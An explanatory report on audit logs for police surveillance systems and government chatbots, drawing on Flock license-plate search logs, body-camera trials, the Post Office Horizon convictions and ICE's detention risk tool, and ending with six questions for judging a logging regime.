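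Searching for the same plate hundreds of times can reveal an officer's misuse even if he enters "investigation" as the reason. Flock's automated review tool, Audit Assistance, checks for this kind of repetition and for bursts of searches at night. According to Flock Safety's *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia*, the tool contributed to the arrest of five officers in that city. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August after learning of misuse through Flock's audit function, as Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*.

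### The redaction failure and the loss of names and plates

Most police departments removed license plates before releasing their logs, but at least four released unredacted logs. Because network logs contain other agencies' searches, each mistake exposed people whom police across the country had looked up. One unredacted file had more than 700,000 searches from June 2025, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Have I Been Flocked put such logs into a searchable database, which it says covers more than 2.3 million plates.

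In December 2025 Flock told police that network logs would no longer include officers' names, license plates or vehicle descriptions, to protect officers and active investigations. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, on the site Have I Been Flocked?, quotes a second email saying that the logs would also omit the free-text reason for each search. A contractor for Flock also asked the site's hosting companies to take the site down. One of them, Cloudflare, refused, citing insufficient evidence of a violation.

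The safety argument has some merit. A drug dealer who finds his plate next to the word "narc" learns that police are watching him. The files also exposed crime victims. EFF and 404 Media both had unredacted logs and chose not to publish them.

However, Flock removed the plates from the network logs that police use, when it could have hidden them only in copies meant for the public. An agency can still see its own officers' searches in full, but it can no longer tell whether an outside officer searched its cameras for one plate 179 times. Replacing each name and plate with a code that stays the same across searches would have kept such patterns visible. People could also have a right to ask whether police have searched for their plate, with a delay for open cases. This would help stalking victims without publishing everyone else's plates.

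Van Pelt (2026), in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, says that Flock edited existing records as well as new ones. Six months earlier, Flock had promised in *Setting the Record Straight* that it preserved every search "permanently" in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras were involved.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told police in an email that activists were turning public records into a weapon. The police chief of Staunton, Virginia, replied that residents' questions were "democracy in action". Staunton canceled its contract with Flock days later.

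### Entries that change between downloads

Van Pelt also reports that entries in the public portal files change between downloads. Each file covers the last 30 days, so two files downloaded a day apart should have the same entries for the 29 days they share. Van Pelt compared eight files from the police in West Des Moines, Iowa, downloaded between March 16 and April 4, 2026. From one file to the next, between 2.6% and 7.1% of the entries for the overlapping days disappeared, and an equal number of new ones appeared. On March 23, for example, the file listed a search at 8:37 p.m. on March 4 with the reason "invest". The next day that entry was gone, and the file had one from 8:26 p.m. with the same reason.

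This doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the log. Van Pelt suggests that Flock may spread entries over several databases, some of which may not be available every time. That would explain missing entries better than it would explain replaced ones. Or the software may display one search from each group of similar ones and not always pick the same one.

Nobody outside the site seems to have confirmed the finding, and Flock doesn't seem to have responded. An AI tool calculated the rates, but the site publishes some of the changed entries so that readers can compare them. The finding doesn't cover network logs, because van Pelt lacks enough overlapping data for them. Anyone can test the claim by downloading the same portal file on two days.

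Even a display fault would be a problem for auditors, because a search shown at 9:45 p.m. instead of 9:00 may appear to fall outside an officer's shift. Publishing a daily hash of the underlying log, as described earlier, would help them distinguish a display fault from an altered record.

### The August 2026 changes

*Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced several changes on August 13, 2026, about a week after The Washington Post published its investigation of officers' misuse. Case numbers and automated review, which had been optional, are to become mandatory for police by the end of 2026. About a third of agencies were already using the review tool.

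| Change | What it could catch or prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A case number for every search, except in emergencies | Searches with no case behind them | An officer can reuse a real number |
| Automated review of all searches | Repeated lookups of one plate | Flock keeps the criteria secret, and nobody independent has tested them |
| Automatic lockout after abnormal activity | More searches before a review | In some towns the reviewer is the police chief, and some of the accused are chiefs |
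| Blocking outside searches by type of offense | Immigration searches where a city forbids them | An officer can choose another offense |
| Deletion of camera data after 7 days by default | Tracking over long periods | Existing customers keep their current periods |

Officers have evaded similar controls before. Flock's earlier filter blocked forbidden search terms but accepted "investigation" and "hehehe", according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). The ACLU also points out that recent arrests don't show how well the review tool works, since it could be catching 95% of offenders or 5%. A police department could roughly estimate the share by running suspicious-looking test searches, like the test prompts described earlier.

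The shorter deletion period applies to the camera data, not to the search logs. It protects drivers, but it may also prevent an auditor who finds a suspicious search a month later from rerunning it to see what the officer saw.

### Whether the public can get the logs

The most useful ruling for requesters is the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Parties' Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August 2023 the ACLU of Massachusetts asked the State Police how often officers had searched the force's license-plate database, who had run the searches and why. The State Police run their own system, so the case didn't involve Flock. The State Police withheld the logs, arguing that criminals could use them to find out they were under investigation.

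On September 2, 2026, the judge rejected that argument because the ACLU had expressly not asked for plate numbers or anything else that would identify the plates. The State Police had also given no factual basis for their claim that the logs would reveal secret techniques. The judge did not rule out temporarily withholding individual entries while an investigation is open. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it came three years after the request.

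In at least some states, public records laws cover data that police store with Flock. A court in Skagit County, Washington, ruled that images from Flock cameras are public records even though the company stores them, according to EFF. Connecticut's freedom of information commission found that a police department had a duty to contact Flock and obtain the data a reporter had requested, as Inside Investigator reports.

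Some legislatures have restricted public access to license-plate reader data. A Washington State law enacted in March 2026 exempts the data from public records requests, according to MRSC's *Closing the Blinds* (2026). Some states' exemptions may be broad enough to cover logs of officers' searches as well as records of drivers' movements. EFF's *Open Records Laws Reveal ALPRs' Sprawling Surveillance* (2026) warns that some recent laws also block information derived from the camera data. A legislature could protect drivers by exempting the camera data and plate numbers while expressly keeping the rest of the search log public.

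### What carries over to chatbot logs

In a single software update, Flock removed fields from its network logs that thousands of police departments had used to check on one another. Any agency that relies on a vendor's log runs a similar risk. An agency that regularly exports its chatbot logs would at least keep the older entries intact.

The Flock studies also benefited because one search can leave records with thousands of agencies, so a department can't keep its searches secret by refusing a records request. A chat usually leaves records only with the agency and its vendor. To study chats from 3,900 agencies, EFF would need most of those agencies to cooperate. A state could make up for this by requiring agencies to deposit their chatbot activity logs with its auditor.

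Prompts are harder to disguise than stated reasons. An officer who types "investigation" as the reason for a search gets the car's location whether or not the reason is true. A chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, so an official who wants bid requirements that exclude a company has to ask for them, as the Bellingham employee did. Requiring officials to state a purpose before each chat would probably produce the same uninformative phrases as Flock's reason field, but keeping the prompts would reveal much more.

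But prompts are also much harder to redact. Deleting the plate column from a spreadsheet takes seconds, even for a million searches, whereas a name can appear anywhere in a chat. Even Flock's logs have this problem on a small scale. Van Pelt found that someone had pasted an entire police record, with a defendant's name and date of birth, into the case number field.

Counting is also less informative for chats than for plate searches. Two thousand searches for one plate are suspicious, but two thousand prompts from one official may only mean a heavy workload. Looking up an ex-partner's plate is an abuse in itself, whereas a chatbot's false summary of an application usually does harm only when an officer relies on it. To find that kind of harm across thousands of cases, auditors need to link each chat to a decision. They could then check, for instance, whether officers who ask the chatbot for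 a recommendation refuse more applicants than colleagues with similar cases.

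## Judging whether logs hold officials to account or protect the agency

A log that helps a refused applicant prove an error can also help the agency's lawyers argue that staff followed procedure. Critics and supporters of record-keeping disagree about which happens more often. Little evidence exists on chatbot logs yet, but other government recording systems have run long enough to show who benefited.

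### How logging can protect the agency

An agency can obey a logging rule without anyone learning anything from the logs. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check whether an organization has a system of controls and look much less at the work itself. Such an auditor would confirm that the immigration office stores every chat and trains its staff, but would never open a chat to see whether the job duties in it are true.

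The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that US employers responded to civil rights laws with written policies and complaint offices, and that courts came to accept these as signs of fair treatment without closely examining whether they worked. A judge could accept a log in the same way, as proof that the agency takes care.

Staff can also manipulate records. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who changed records in bulk to meet performance targets, then changed them back after the audit. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. The respondents came from an online panel and worked in many industries, so the survey can't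 show how common evasion is in government.

Logs can also lead people to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold a human responsible for an automated system's actions even if that person had little control over them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish compares this to the nearest operator absorbing the blame, which protects the system. A column in The Observer applies the idea to the safety driver in an Uber test car.

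An interaction log makes it easy to blame officers for their managers' decisions, because each entry identifies a user but usually not a manager. Suppose an office expects each officer to decide 40 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and then installs a chatbot that sometimes invents job duties. The log will show that an officer spent two minutes on a false summary and sent the letter, but not who set the target or chose the chatbot. Axon's acknowledgment form has a similar effect, because the police officer has to vouch for sentences the software wrote.

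Finally, a log can make a token human review look real. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. They tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and instructions to verify it. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. When people do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

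Green argues that these policies shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff. They also let an agency praise an algorithm's accuracy and then point to the human reviewer when someone objects. Austria's employment service, for instance, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a "second opinion" when criticized.

If officers have to click "reviewed" before each letter goes out, an agency can show a court a thousand clicks as proof of human judgment. But if the log's timestamps show that officers typically clicked 20 seconds after the draft appeared, they can't have checked it against a 60-page file. Who gets to analyze the log determines whether the court hears about the number of clicks or their timing.

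### The case for logging

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether it was right. Officials must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they can't rely on relevant facts that are wrong. They may take advice but can't hand the whole decision to someone else. A court can check much of this from records without understanding how the model works. In the immigration example, the chat could show that the officer relied on false duties or asked the chatbot to decide.

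Cobbe and colleagues want records from every stage, including why the agency bought the system, how developers tested it and what happened to the people it affected. This partly answers Elish's concern, because the records would then include the manager's choices as well as the officer's clicks. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that recording everything can hide what matters, while incomplete records can lead people to misplace blame. Records should therefore be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will judge them.

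Kroll (2021) similarly argues in *Outlining Traceability* that records should connect what a system did with how and why people built it. An investigator should be able to trace a false statement in the letter back to the system's output, then to any hidden instruction that encouraged it, and then to the manager who approved that instruction.

These proposals are a weaker answer to Power, since an agency can produce documents for every stage that nobody reads.

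Supporters also expect logging to deter misconduct, but it can do so only if officials believe that someone may read what they type. The Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would exclude a bidder, even though the city might have to release the chats. If auditors read a random 5,000 of an agency's 50 million yearly exchanges, each exchange has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being read. Auditors would deter more misconduct by concentrating on contracts and refusals.

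### When a log clears an official

A log that supports the agency can still serve the public. If an officer read the whole file, corrected the chatbot and had good grounds for refusal, the log protects the officer from undeserved discipline and may save the applicant from paying for a hopeless appeal. It also helps investigators find the source of an error. If the chat contains the correct job duties, they can stop examining the chatbot and look at the letter template.

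This benefit depends on the agency also having to disclose damaging logs. Suppose 100 applicants complain, and the logs support the officer in 70 cases and reveal a mistake in 30. An agency that can choose might release the 70 and withhold the rest as exempt. Every released log would be genuine, but someone who saw only those logs would get the impression that officers never make mistakes. An agency could avoid this by giving an ombudsman the log in every disputed case, before its own lawyers know whether the log helps the agency.

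### What police body cameras changed

Supporters of logging expect it to improve officials' use of AI, much as many people expected body cameras to improve police conduct. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this expectation about cameras in Washington, DC, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Officers mostly complied, and those assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

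The researchers tracked the officers for at least seven months and based their main results on the 1,922 who worked in the city's seven police districts. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of cameras, per 1,000 officers a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | 74 more | 97 fewer to 245 more |
| Complaints from the public | 57 more | 23 fewer to 137 more |
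| Arrests for disorderly conduct | 128 fewer | 671 fewer to 415 more |

All three ranges include zero, so the trial found no clear effect on any of these outcomes. One possible reason is that officers with and without cameras worked together on about a third of calls. But force and complaints didn't change in either group after the cameras arrived, which makes this explanation less likely.

The figures for force also come from officers' own reports. If cameras led officers to report incidents they would once have left out, the extra reports could mask a real decline in the use of force. Yokum and colleagues consider a large hidden effect implausible.

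The result gives reason to doubt that a log will improve behavior by itself. The remote workers in Almog's study changed how they used AI, but they knew that an evaluator who could affect their contracts would see how they used it. A police officer, by contrast, may reasonably expect that nobody will watch most of the footage.

Prosecutors use body-camera footage mainly against the public. Merola, Lum and colleagues (2016), in *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts*, surveyed 1,005 state prosecutors' offices and received 321 replies. In places with body cameras, 92.6% of offices had used footage to prosecute a private citizen, and 8.3% had used it to prosecute a police officer. The researchers note that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because prosecutors charge far more citizens than police officers. But cities had promoted the cameras as a way to hold police accountable, and 62.7%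 of lead prosecutors expected the footage to help the prosecution more than the defense. Conversations with public chatbots could similarly become evidence against the people who asked the questions.

*Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) found a benefit that the Washington trial wasn't designed to measure. It examined the spread of body cameras across North Carolina from 2014 to 2019 and found that they reduced the incarceration rate for Black people by 10.5%. Most of the reduction came from decisions made after the arrest, not from fewer arrests, according to the study. Footage gives prosecutors a way to check the police report. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes that coincided with the cameras could account for some of the effect.

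The two studies are compatible, because cameras may do little to change how officers behave on the street but still change how much others trust their reports. This suggests giving AI logs to whoever makes the next decision, such as a supervisor or an appeals judge, instead of storing them in case of a scandal.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

The UK Post Office used records from Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, to convict innocent people. Horizon was installed in branches from 1999 and calculated how much money each one should have. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran many of the branches were liable for shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. In many cases the main evidence was a shortfall reported by Horizon.

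English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could print reports for their own branches, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and a record of known errors. Defendants largely depended on the Post Office, their accuser, to obtain and disclose the data, so they had to find a fault in the system without the records that would have revealed it.

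In *Bates v Post Office*, a group lawsuit by sub-postmasters, the High Court ruled in 2019 that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's own error records were important evidence. The Court of Appeal overturned dozens of convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that canceled most of the others.

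A hash chain, which makes tampering detectable, might have exposed some of Fujitsu's changes, but not the totals that a software error had already corrupted. An official accused because of a faulty chatbot log, such as Copilot's in 2025, would need the complete entries, the vendor's list of known faults, and an independent expert to test both.

### The detention risk tool

In a New York case, by contrast, an agency's own data helped expose a policy it denied having. Since 2013, officers of the US immigration agency ICE have used a risk assessment program when deciding whether to detain people they arrest. The program was supposed to discourage officers from detaining low-risk people, according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the program's data.

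The New York Civil Liberties Union, or NYCLU, requested the data under freedom of information law and had to sue ICE to get them. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analyzed the data for a lawsuit by detainees. Hausman concluded that ICE appeared to have removed the program's ability to recommend bond, a payment that secures a person's release, around 2015. It appeared to have removed the option to recommend release around 2017. Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, gives Hausman's figures for people the program rated as a low danger and a low flight risk:

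| Period | People rated low-risk | Released | Bond set | Share released or given bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | 874 | 348 | 61 | 47% |
| June 6, 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 9 | 3 | 4% |

At the earlier rate, about 151 of the 322 people in the second group would have been released or given bond, instead of 12. The plaintiffs often cited a fall to 3%, which leaves out the people who were given bond.

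ICE denied having a policy of detaining everyone. It said officers considered each case individually and that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. That could explain a high detention rate overall, but it doesn't easily explain the fall in releases among people whom ICE's program rated as low-risk. Judge Hellerstein agreed with the plaintiffs that the numbers "speak for themselves" and found the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. In March 2020 he ordered ICE to return to individual assessments.

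The data were especially valuable because courts can't review ICE's discretionary judgment in a single detention case. Detainees could ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but often only after weeks in detention. The pattern gave them a legal argument that none of them had alone, because US courts can infer an unwritten policy from an agency's conduct. Showing the pattern required only a rating, a recommendation and a final decision for each person, without any prompts or explanations from the program.

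Exposing the policy did much less to change it. NYCLU (2020) later told the court that ICE was still using the altered program and that its few steps to comply included creating a form. When the parties settled in 2022, ICE did not concede that the policy had ever existed (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement*, 2022). The settlement required officers to document their assessment of each person and gave the plaintiffs' lawyers regular reports, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

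From March 2022 to February 2025, ICE's New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%. In August 2025, Hellerstein found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way", according to Newsday. He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE fails to comply. One of those lawyers told City Limits it wasn't clear what compliance would look like.

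The required paperwork resembles the rituals that Power described, since officers had to document individual assessments while almost nobody was released. But the reports gave outsiders evidence, which a judge could act on, that the settlement wasn't working. Without the reports, ICE could have pointed to the completed forms as evidence that it was complying.

### Six questions to ask about a log

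Anyone judging a logging regime can put these questions to the agency and ask for evidence of each answer:

| Question | A failing answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the log capture the AI's contribution? | "We record who used the tool and when" | The AI's original text for one past decision, to compare with the final document |
| Can the agency switch the log off or delete it? | An administrator can do either without anyone outside noticing, or chats expire before the deadline for complaints | The retention settings, and a record of changes to them held outside the agency |
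| Who outside the agency can open it? | Nobody, or only people who can afford to sue | The name of an outside body with access, and the date it last used that access |
| Can the affected person learn that it exists? | The decision letter doesn't mention AI, or a general notice says that staff "may use" it | A real letter that says whether AI was used and how to request the log |
| Does anyone review it unprompted? | "The logs are available if there is a complaint" | The date, sample size and findings of the last routine review |
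| Has it ever led to a correction or sanction? | The agency counts stored chats and trained staff, or has punished only junior users | A decision it reversed, a setting it changed or a manager it held responsible |

Good answers to the other questions achieve little if the log doesn't capture what the AI contributed or if nobody outside the agency can open it. Almost every agency can technically switch off its own log, so the answer to the second question depends on whether anyone else would find out.

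ICE's detention data would pass the first question because they linked the program's ratings and recommendations to officers' decisions. Before the lawsuits, they would have failed the third. They do only moderately well on the sixth because, although they led to court orders, the office was still detaining nearly everyone three years after the settlement.

A new logging system has no record of corrections yet, so the agency can run a drill instead. It plants a false statement in a fictional case and asks an outside reviewer to trace its source, using only the access a real complainant or ombudsman would have. If the reviewer can't find the source, a real applicant probably won't either.
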